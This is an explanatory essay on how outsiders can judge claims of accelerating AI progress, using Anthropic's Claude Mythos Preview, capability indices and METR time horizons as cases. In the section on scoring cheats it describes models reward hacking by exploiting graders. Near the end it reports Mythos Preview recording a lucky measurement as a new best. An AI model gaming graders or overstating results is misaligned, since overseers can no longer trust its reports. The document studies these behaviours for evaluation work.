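# Judging Claims of a Sudden Jump in AI Capability from Outside the Laboratory

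## What it means to say that AI progress has accelerated

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced on April 7, 2026 but did not release to the public. The main published source on it is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and risks. The *System Card* describes a "striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, and gives the new model's hacking skill as the main reason for withholding it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, working on its own. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it did not put on general sale.

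A limited group got the model through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic restricted their use to cybersecurity work. It later added about 150 organisations, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the successor model, Mythos 5.1, still went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

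Everyone else, including most of the researchers who follow AI progress and most of the officials who have to plan for it, had to judge the announcement from documents. The question became more pressing in November 2026, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a US nonprofit that measures AI systems' ability to do long tasks) estimated after a review inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported the estimate.

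### Better, above trend, faster

People who say that AI has "taken a leap" may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would support each is different.

People who say AI progress has accelerated may mean that the new model is better than the last one. Checking this requires scores for both models on the same test. It is true of almost every major release, and it doesn't show whether progress has sped up, because steady progress also produces a better model each time.

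People who say that AI progress has accelerated may mean that a new model is above trend. To check this, an analyst plots the scores of earlier models against their release dates and fits a line through them. The new score is a jump if it sits above the line by more than the usual scatter. The size of the jump depends on whether the line follows one company's frontier or the whole industry's, where the frontier is the best score reached by a given date. A model may score well above its maker's earlier models while only catching up with a competitor.

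People who say that AI progress has accelerated may mean that the rate of progress has risen and stayed higher. This is acceleration, and it appears as a steeper slope across several models, so you can't detect it from a single model.

The Mythos Preview system card makes three claims about progress, each with less confidence than the last. It states without qualification that the model is Anthropic's most capable to date. It describes the gains as above the company's previous trend, with large error bars. It also reports that Anthropic's own capability index had started rising faster, but adds that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models."

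Public discussion has been less careful. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam compared 2026 statements about the "singularity" by Elon Musk and the heads of Nvidia, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that they used the word for different positions. Shivam also reported release dates that look like acceleration but may not be. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73 to the one after that. Shorter gaps alone are weak evidence of faster progress. A company that improves by 14 points a year can release a 7-point gain every six months or a gain of just over 2 points every two months, and its rate of improvement is the same.

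### A worked example

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 14 points a year. When a new model comes out, the trend line stands at 160 and the model scores 166. The 6-point gap equals about five months of progress at the old rate. Six months later, the trend line has reached 167 and the company releases its next model. Here are three scores that model might get.

| What happened | Next model's score | Distance above the old line | Gain in six months |
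|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting step | 173 | 6 | 7 |
| The slope doubled | 180 | 13 | 14 |
| Progress brought forward | 167 | 0 | 1 |

With a lasting step, the company keeps its five-month lead over the old schedule and goes on at the old speed. With a doubled slope, the lead grows by another 14 points every year. If progress was only brought forward, the first model came early and the second one merely arrived on time. (A first score that was simply too high, through measurement error, would leave the same trace.)

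On release day, nobody can tell these cases apart, because the only new evidence is the score of 166. Fitting a line does not help much. Suppose the previous model came out six months earlier and scored 153, on trend. A line from 153 to 166 climbs 13 points in half a year, or 26 a year, nearly double the old rate. An analyst would get that same number whichever row of the table later came true. The steeper slope could also appear without a jump. If the rate of progress had doubled about five months before the release, and no model had come out in the meantime, the new model would also score 6 points above the old trend.

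The difference matters a lot for anyone making plans. Two years after the first release, models are still 6 points above the old line if the jump was a lasting step, 34 points above it if the slope doubled, and back on it if progress was only brought forward.

Real data can contain both a step and a steeper slope. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of progress. On three of the measures, two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from machine-learning tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI pointed out that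 the three accelerating measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies have focused their training most. Anyone claiming that progress has accelerated therefore needs to specify which tasks they mean.

A claim that progress has accelerated also needs to say how long the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on METR's 2026 figures, estimated that one measure was improving about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, had started as a small share of the computing budget and could not keep growing at the same rate once that share was large. A speed-up of that kind would be temporary, even though it would last through several models.

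### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. *AI Measurement Science* points out that accuracy across a dataset reveals little about why a model succeeds, where it fails or how far its abilities carry beyond the test. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, by Epoch AI's count, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores stop separating them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* noted in 2025 that this leaves no basis for a long-term trend line.

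The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way round this. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability $C$. Each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

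$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the known scores at once. Benchmarks that share some models tie the scale together, even if no model has taken every test. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the units come from two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and release dates play no part in the fit.

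An ECI point is therefore abstract, but it can be converted into expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. If a model that scores 50% on both gains the 6 points of the worked example, its expected score under the formula rises to about 78% on ARC-AGI and about 62% on WeirdML.

One point may not represent the same amount of ability all along the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, likens the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions set the intervals on both scales. Going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment as going from 85 to 100. This objection applies to "above trend" and most strongly to "twice as fast", which is a ratio of intervals. It does not affect "better", which requires only that the scale put models in the right order. Agreement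 between measures built in different ways is some evidence that the intervals are meaningful, though according to the essay a shared measurement artefact could also produce it.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies the same method to different data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduced the method and lists detecting rapid accelerations among its uses. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic fitted its index to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and to several hundred benchmarks, most of which only Anthropic holds. Because few models and tests link the internal scores to the public ones, an AECI score is not equivalent to the same ECI score. An outsider can repeat the procedure on public benchmarks but cannot reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

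METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on tasks that run from seconds to many hours, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Horizons have grown exponentially, so on this measure steady progress means a constant doubling time and acceleration means a shorter one. A horizon that grows 3 times a year doubles about every seven and a half months, and one that grows 10 times a year doubles about every three and a half.

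The time horizon can only measure capability up to the difficulty of METR's hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of those tasks, and Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

### Models that outsiders never see

Each of these trends also depends on which models are included. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR, in its industry review for February and March 2026, put the time horizon of the public frontier at about 12 hours and judged that companies' internal models were likely at 16 hours or more.

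The public trend shows the right rate of progress, only late, if the gap between internal and public models stays constant, but it understates the rate if the gap is widening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that by November 2026 Anthropic had at least three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), argued that the public models alone could mean that Mythos was a single step and the pace never changed, but that the internal models rule this out.

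### The ladder of access

In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that it is hard for outsiders and policy makers to get a strong sense of the rate of AI progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. The difficulty depends on what outsiders and policy makers are allowed to see.

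A reader who has only published documents must take the developer's scores on trust. The reader can check the claim that a new model is "better" only for consistency. If the developer reports enough public benchmarks, the reader can also check the claim that the model is "above trend" by drawing the earlier trend line from independent data and comparing the model with it. Checking the claim that progress is "faster" requires the documents on later models.

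When a model is public, outsiders can run their own tests. This settles whether the model is better than earlier ones and gives an independent estimate of how far above trend it is. After a few more releases, outsiders can also test whether progress has become faster, though only for the models the company chooses to release. The general public never got access to Mythos Preview, and Glasswing's partners could use it only for cybersecurity. METR, Epoch AI and some government bodies tested it before the announcement. Anthropic noted that severe time limits on one set of outside tests, on automated AI research, made the results a lower bound.

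Access to a model without safeguards matters when testing dangerous skills, because a model that refuses to write an attack gets the same score as one that can't. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards and used it for some of the risk tests in the system card. Testers with such a version can properly measure whether a model is "better" or "above trend" at hacking or biology. To measure "faster", they would also need such versions of the older models, or they would mistake the effect of removing safeguards for progress.

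Inside access, meaning access to a developer's non-public data, unreleased scores and staff, is the only level of access that lets an outsider test whether progress is faster across all existing models and investigate the cause. METR had it at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Inside access shortens the wait for the next data point, because the next model exists internally before it is public, but does not eliminate it. This is one reason to assess a company periodically instead of assessing a model on its release day. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended such periodic reviews for risks from misalignment, and they work equally well for measuring the rate of progress.

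People with access to a lab's internal evidence can reach a different conclusion from those who see only what it publishes. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had both the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August, along with other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration under way. Readers of the review cannot repeat the comparison. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so people outside METR still have to rely on a published document, trusting METR instead of Anthropic.

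## How to tell a one-off jump from a faster trend

Once later models have come out, analysts can distinguish between a lasting one-off jump, a doubling of the rate of progress, and progress that came earlier than it otherwise would have. They do this by fitting several lines to the same scores and checking whether a more complicated line improves the fit enough to justify its complexity.

### Fitting the lines

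The analyst starts by choosing a measure and a set of models. Most trend analyses use only the frontier, because small, cheap releases would pull the line down without telling anyone how good the best systems are. The analyst then fits one straight line through the scores:

$$y = a + bt$$

Here $y$ is a model's score, $t$ is its release date in years and $b$ is the rate of progress. The fitted line uses the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and the line (RSS, the residual sum of squares). It represents the hypothesis that the trend has not changed.

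The rival view is a line with a bend in it:

$$y = a + bt + d\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The break date is $\tau$. Before it, the last term is zero and the slope is $b$. After it, the slope is $b+d$, and the two pieces meet at $\tau$. The slope ratio is therefore

$$\frac{b+d}{b}$$

and equals 2 when $d=b$. The analyst doesn't have to know the break date beforehand, because the computer can try every possible date and keep the one with the smallest RSS.

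A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since it becomes the straight one when $d=0$. So the analyst has to charge it for its extra parameters. A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower is better:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, two for the straight line and four for the bent one. The bent line scores better only if it cuts the total squared error by at least 29% with 16 models, or about 40% with 8. A slightly better score is weak evidence of a bend, because trying many possible dates makes it more likely that a bend at one of them will fit the noise.

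Two lines that meet have no room for a jump, though, so this fit turns a jump into a steeper slope. Take the earlier example of an index that rises by 14 points a year, and suppose one model brings a lasting step of 6 points. Hold the old line fixed, put the bend at the step, and fit a year of evenly spaced models after it. The fit gives 9 extra points a year, a slope ratio of 1.6, although the rate of progress never changed. After two years the same step still gives a ratio of 1.3. To avoid this mistake, the analyst adds a step of size $s$ that switches on at the break date:

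$$y = a + bt + s\,\mathbf{1}[t\ge\tau] + d\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

A clear $s$ with $d$ near zero means a jump, and a clear $d$ with $s$ near zero means acceleration. If both are clear, progress jumped and also accelerated. If progress was only brought forward, one point sits above the trend line, which otherwise continues as before.

### How many later models it takes

Suppose the old slope is 14 points a year, the analyst knows it exactly, and it then doubles. The company releases a frontier model every two months, and the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table gives the standard error of the estimated extra slope, in points a year. The usual rule of thumb is that an estimate should be at least twice its standard error. The true extra slope is 14, so the standard error has to fall to 7 or less.

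| Models since the change | Error if the analyst assumes there was no jump | Error if a jump is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 8.0 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

An analyst needs three models if they rule out a jump in advance, and five if they want to tell a faster trend from a jump. With five models, the doubling would pass the test only about two times in three; with six, about nine times in ten.

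Releasing models six times as often only halves the wait, because the estimate depends heavily on how much time the models cover. The test needs seven models if the company releases one every month, which takes six months, and three models if it releases one every six months, which takes a year. The wait is therefore six months to a year under these generous assumptions, and longer in practice because the old slope and the break date are also uncertain.

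One popular test can't by itself distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend. After the Mythos Preview announcement, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single data point has a minimal effect on the best-guess trend, and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. If they fell back to the old line, that would count against both a lasting step and a doubled slope. But either could still be true if they stayed above it, and the distance from the old line would have to keep growing to indicate a faster trend.

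A company's unreleased models can supply some of the missing data points. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes such models. The Indian Express reports that estimate as a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, thezvi notes.

### Epoch AI's study of four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most systematic public attempt at this kind of comparison. Its four measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, the set of machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools.

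The best fit on the first three measures used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. This fit can distinguish a jump from an acceleration, and it showed both. The alternatives included a bent line, with its break date selected by BIC, and curves that steepened continuously, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The best fit groups models by type, so it needs no break date. Epoch AI places the change at the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and warns that the division is not clean. Within the same few months, companies began to use more computing power for each answer, increased their use of reinforcement learning and had their models write out their reasoning. Readers can't separate the effects of these changes using the scores.

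Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models' scores, predicted the scores of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. This procedure penalizes complexity, because a curve with too many parameters fits the noise in the early data and then predicts badly. Epoch AI also left out single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

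For any single measure, several curves that rise faster than a straight line predicted well, often almost as well as the best one, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The study is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 onward is wrong for these three measures, but weaker evidence for what should replace it. This matters for forecasts because a bend followed by steady, faster progress leads to a very different 2028 from a curve that keeps getting steeper.

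On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits, so progress there may not have sped up. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little statistical power to detect a break. Suppose four models over one year, again with a scatter of 3 points, gave an old slope of 14 points a year. That slope would be uncertain by about 8 points a year either way, so a new slope of 20 would be consistent with no change. The WeirdML result is a reason not to assume that the acceleration is general, but it can't establish that progress on such tasks was steady.

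The break in this study also came two years earlier than the one people debated after Mythos Preview. A model can be far above the 2023 trend line and still be exactly on the faster trend that began in 2024.

### Start dates, companies and scales

METR's estimates of how quickly the frontier time horizon doubles vary a lot with the period measured. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and published doubling times for three starting years (METR, 2026).

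| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With the new tasks, progress since 2024 was 2.2 times as fast as over the whole series but only 1.5 times as fast as since 2023. Neither ratio compares the recent rate with the earlier one, because each longer period includes the fast recent years. To find the rate before 2024, an analyst has to fit the earlier models separately. The start date also affects which kind of curve appears to fit best. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a plain exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Epoch AI found its break in data that start later and continue for another year.

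The two columns differ because METR changed the tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, though the models on the two lists were mostly the same. The 2019 row hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. METR considers the new set of tasks better and thinks it probably measures a slightly different trend. The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the period since 2024.

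Errors in the human working times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. An error that grows with task difficulty could change the doubling time. If METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and so would the recent horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

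The answer can also depend on which company is tracked. Todd reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview about on trend for the whole industry, although on Anthropic's own index it looked like six months of progress in two months. He notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up. Epoch AI's study reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of preparing its data, including one that keeps frequent releases from looking like fast progress. But none of the four follows a single company, so the study does not settle this question.

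The slope ratio doesn't depend on an index's units or zero point, so multiplying every score by ten or adding 50 to each leaves it unchanged. But stretching one part of the scale does change it, which means unequal intervals can make steady progress look like acceleration.

METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption, recalculates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

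The frontier crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, which scored about 3.5 minutes in METR's January figures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored about 5 minutes, so the period since 2024 starts inside the stretch. Some of the speed METR measured in that period may therefore come from the tasks. The tasks can't explain all of it, because the frontier then rose from 60 minutes to 320 with Claude Opus 4.5, a range where Fithian found the relation close to straight again.

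### The measurement ceiling

For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

The 50% time horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate $h$ reliably, METR needs both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. METR was running out of tasks that the best models of 2026 failed. Its January set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the times for the other 26.

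The uncertainty became very large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress even at the rate since 2024. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, said the measurement was as noisy as METR had warned.

Noise that affected all models alike would do little harm to the trend. Near the ceiling it mostly affects the newest models, and the known errors mostly push their horizons up. In March 2026, METR (2026) worked through them, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example:

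- Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve and so lengthen the horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.
- Without the publicly available tasks the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
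- The tasks with the longest estimated times are probably the ones whose times METR overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not exclude anything from no reduction to 60%.
- METR had also made a mistake in its fitting method. Fixing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less.

Errors of this kind raise the most recent end of the trend line, as an acceleration would. They are too small to produce the whole trend. A 40% cut removes about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the rate since 2024. But an error of that size can easily make one model look above the trend.

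The 80% horizon is a partial check, because it is much shorter than the 50% horizon and so further below the ceiling. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6, which seemed to leap ahead at 50%, fell on a straight line with its predecessors at 80%. Todd read the charts the same way. The two horizons had long moved together, so their divergence suggests that part of the leap was noise. However, errors in task length tend to make the 80% figure too low.

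When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR also does not test every model, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among those without a measured time horizon. The chart therefore had too few later points to settle whether the slope had changed, at the time when people most wanted to know.

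Evaluators must also choose how to score cheating. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. At METR, software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. When a model nears the limit of what the test can measure, the reviewers' scoring rule can affect the result more than the model's skill does.

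Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of about 16 hours and has 40 honest successes, 20 cheats and 40 failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 50% if the analyst leaves them out and 60% if they count as successes. With a slope $\beta$ of about 0.58, the value that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons imply, these rates give horizons of roughly 8, 16 and 32 hours. If newer models also cheat more often than older ones, counting cheats as successes will make the trend steeper, and an analyst could mistake the increase in cheating for an increase in ability.

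### METR's longer tasks

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. Exponential growth in a time horizon appears as a straight line on the usual logarithmic chart, so the description fits steady fast progress as well as it fits a recent speed-up.

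Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

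Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but changing the tasks can itself make the trend steeper, as happened in the January revision. A doubling time from the new tasks is comparable with an older one only if METR also runs the older models on them. Human working times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive and METR relies on estimates instead. The open-ended tasks could still help show whether progress has also sped up on work that a computer can't check, which Epoch AI's study left open. If METR gives the same judgment tasks to several generations of models, analysts can fit a separate trend line for judgment and see whether it also gets steeper.

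## The capability index evidence for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic based its claim of faster progress on a bent line fitted to the AECI scores of about nine of its own models. Only Mythos Preview scored clearly above the earlier trend.

### How Anthropic calculated the slope

Anthropic entered each configuration of a model separately in the AECI, so a model tested both with and without written-out reasoning counts twice. A model with results on only a few tests has wider error bars.

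Mythos Preview's error bars are also wide because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, and an easy test gives little information about a strong model. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, one percentage point of score corresponds to 0.19 index points for a model that scores 50%, but to a full index point for a model that scores 95%. The same marking error therefore moves the stronger model's estimate about five times as far.

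Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that held the middle 95% of the results. These error bars probably understate the uncertainty. For a simple average, the method gives a spread only half the usual standard error, because each subset keeps most of the full set. Every subset also comes from the tests that Anthropic tracks. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

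To measure the change in slope, Anthropic took the best configuration of each Claude model and kept only the frontier models. It then fitted a line with one bend three times, placing the bend at a different one of the last three frontier models before Mythos Preview each time. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of the jump, gives the slopes at both ends of that range. The rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6.

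A steep final segment could be an illusion that appears whenever a new model comes out. To check, Anthropic refitted the whole index as of each earlier model's release, using only the data available then, and looked at whether that model had also seemed to break the trend. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. Anthropic first describes the ratio as relatively stable under these removals, but acknowledges in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. The evidence for an upward bend is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

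### The threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic wanted the slope for a decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which risks it must assess and guard against as its models improve. One of those risks is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In spring 2026, version 3.1 of the policy set two alternative tests for this risk. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace (in Anthropic's shorthand, two years of progress in one).

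The threshold depends on the cause of a speedup as well as its size, so a lab that doubles its pace by hiring people or buying chips does not cross it. Anthropic also did not treat doubled output per person as doubled progress, because it expects diminishing returns from research effort.

The slope ratio can therefore rule out that the threshold has been crossed, but it cannot confirm it. Anthropic reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. A speedup would need investigation because it could have other causes. Even the first inference holds only if other influences stay roughly constant, since AI could double the pace of research while a shortage of computing power cancelled the gain, and the trend line would stay straight.

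Anthropic had relied on a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but its recent models already passed nearly all of them. The slope didn't rule it out either, because most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 lies above 2. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence that AI had not caused the bend.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic gave four reasons:

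- Human researchers made the advances that it could identify. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. If AI did contribute, the credit belongs to earlier models, and any help from Mythos Preview would show up only in its successors.
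- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress.
- Staff had claimed several major research contributions by the model in its first weeks. When Anthropic followed these up, the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or the model had carried out a person's plan.

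Anthropic would not publish the evidence from the interviews because the details of the advances were sensitive research. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least support publicly. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but everyone else has to take its word on the one reason that directly explains the bend. The point about timing needs no private data, but it would hold whatever had caused the bend.

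Outsiders could check the productivity argument, and they disputed it. Anthropic observed an uplift of roughly 4-fold and estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take one about ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a public forecasting model from the AI Futures Project would put the requirement at around 8-fold. It asked Anthropic to publish its modelling or let third parties review it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, estimated that a 4-fold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

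To compare the three positions, suppose an uplift of $U$ multiplies the rate of progress by $U^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ measures how much progress depends on researchers' output. If doubling the rate takes a 40-fold uplift, $\lambda$ is about 0.19, and a 4-fold uplift makes progress 1.3 times as fast. If doubling takes only an 8-fold uplift, $\lambda$ is 0.33, and a 4-fold uplift makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate implies a $\lambda$ of 0.40, so an uplift of less than 6-fold would double the rate.

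All three put Mythos Preview below the threshold, but they disagree widely about how far below. Greenblatt also doubted the survey figure and, according to Todd, put the true uplift at about 1.6-fold, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Opus 4.6, which was available earlier, had helped staff less than Mythos Preview did, so on any of these estimates AI assistance looks too weak to explain a slope ratio of 2 or more.

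Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this decision mostly on its own experience of using the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of qualifying after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures. In one session, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

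### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 for general sale, describing it as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. Its system card includes numbers that make the size of the jump easier to work out. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the capability index scores of its eight frontier models up to and including Opus 4.6, and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 above it.

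Dividing by the slope turns these distances into time:

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6}\times 12\approx 5.1\text{ months}\qquad\qquad\frac{1.0}{13.6}\times 12\approx 0.9\text{ months}$$

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the earlier trend. Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the trend's margin of error.

The same figures help explain the slope ratios. Suppose the old trend never changed, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on it, and Mythos Preview alone scored 5.8 points above it. Fitting a bent line that doesn't allow for a jump would then give nearly the same ratios as Anthropic found.

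| Break placed at | Ratio in the Mythos Preview card | Ratio from one high score on an unchanged trend |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 3.6 |

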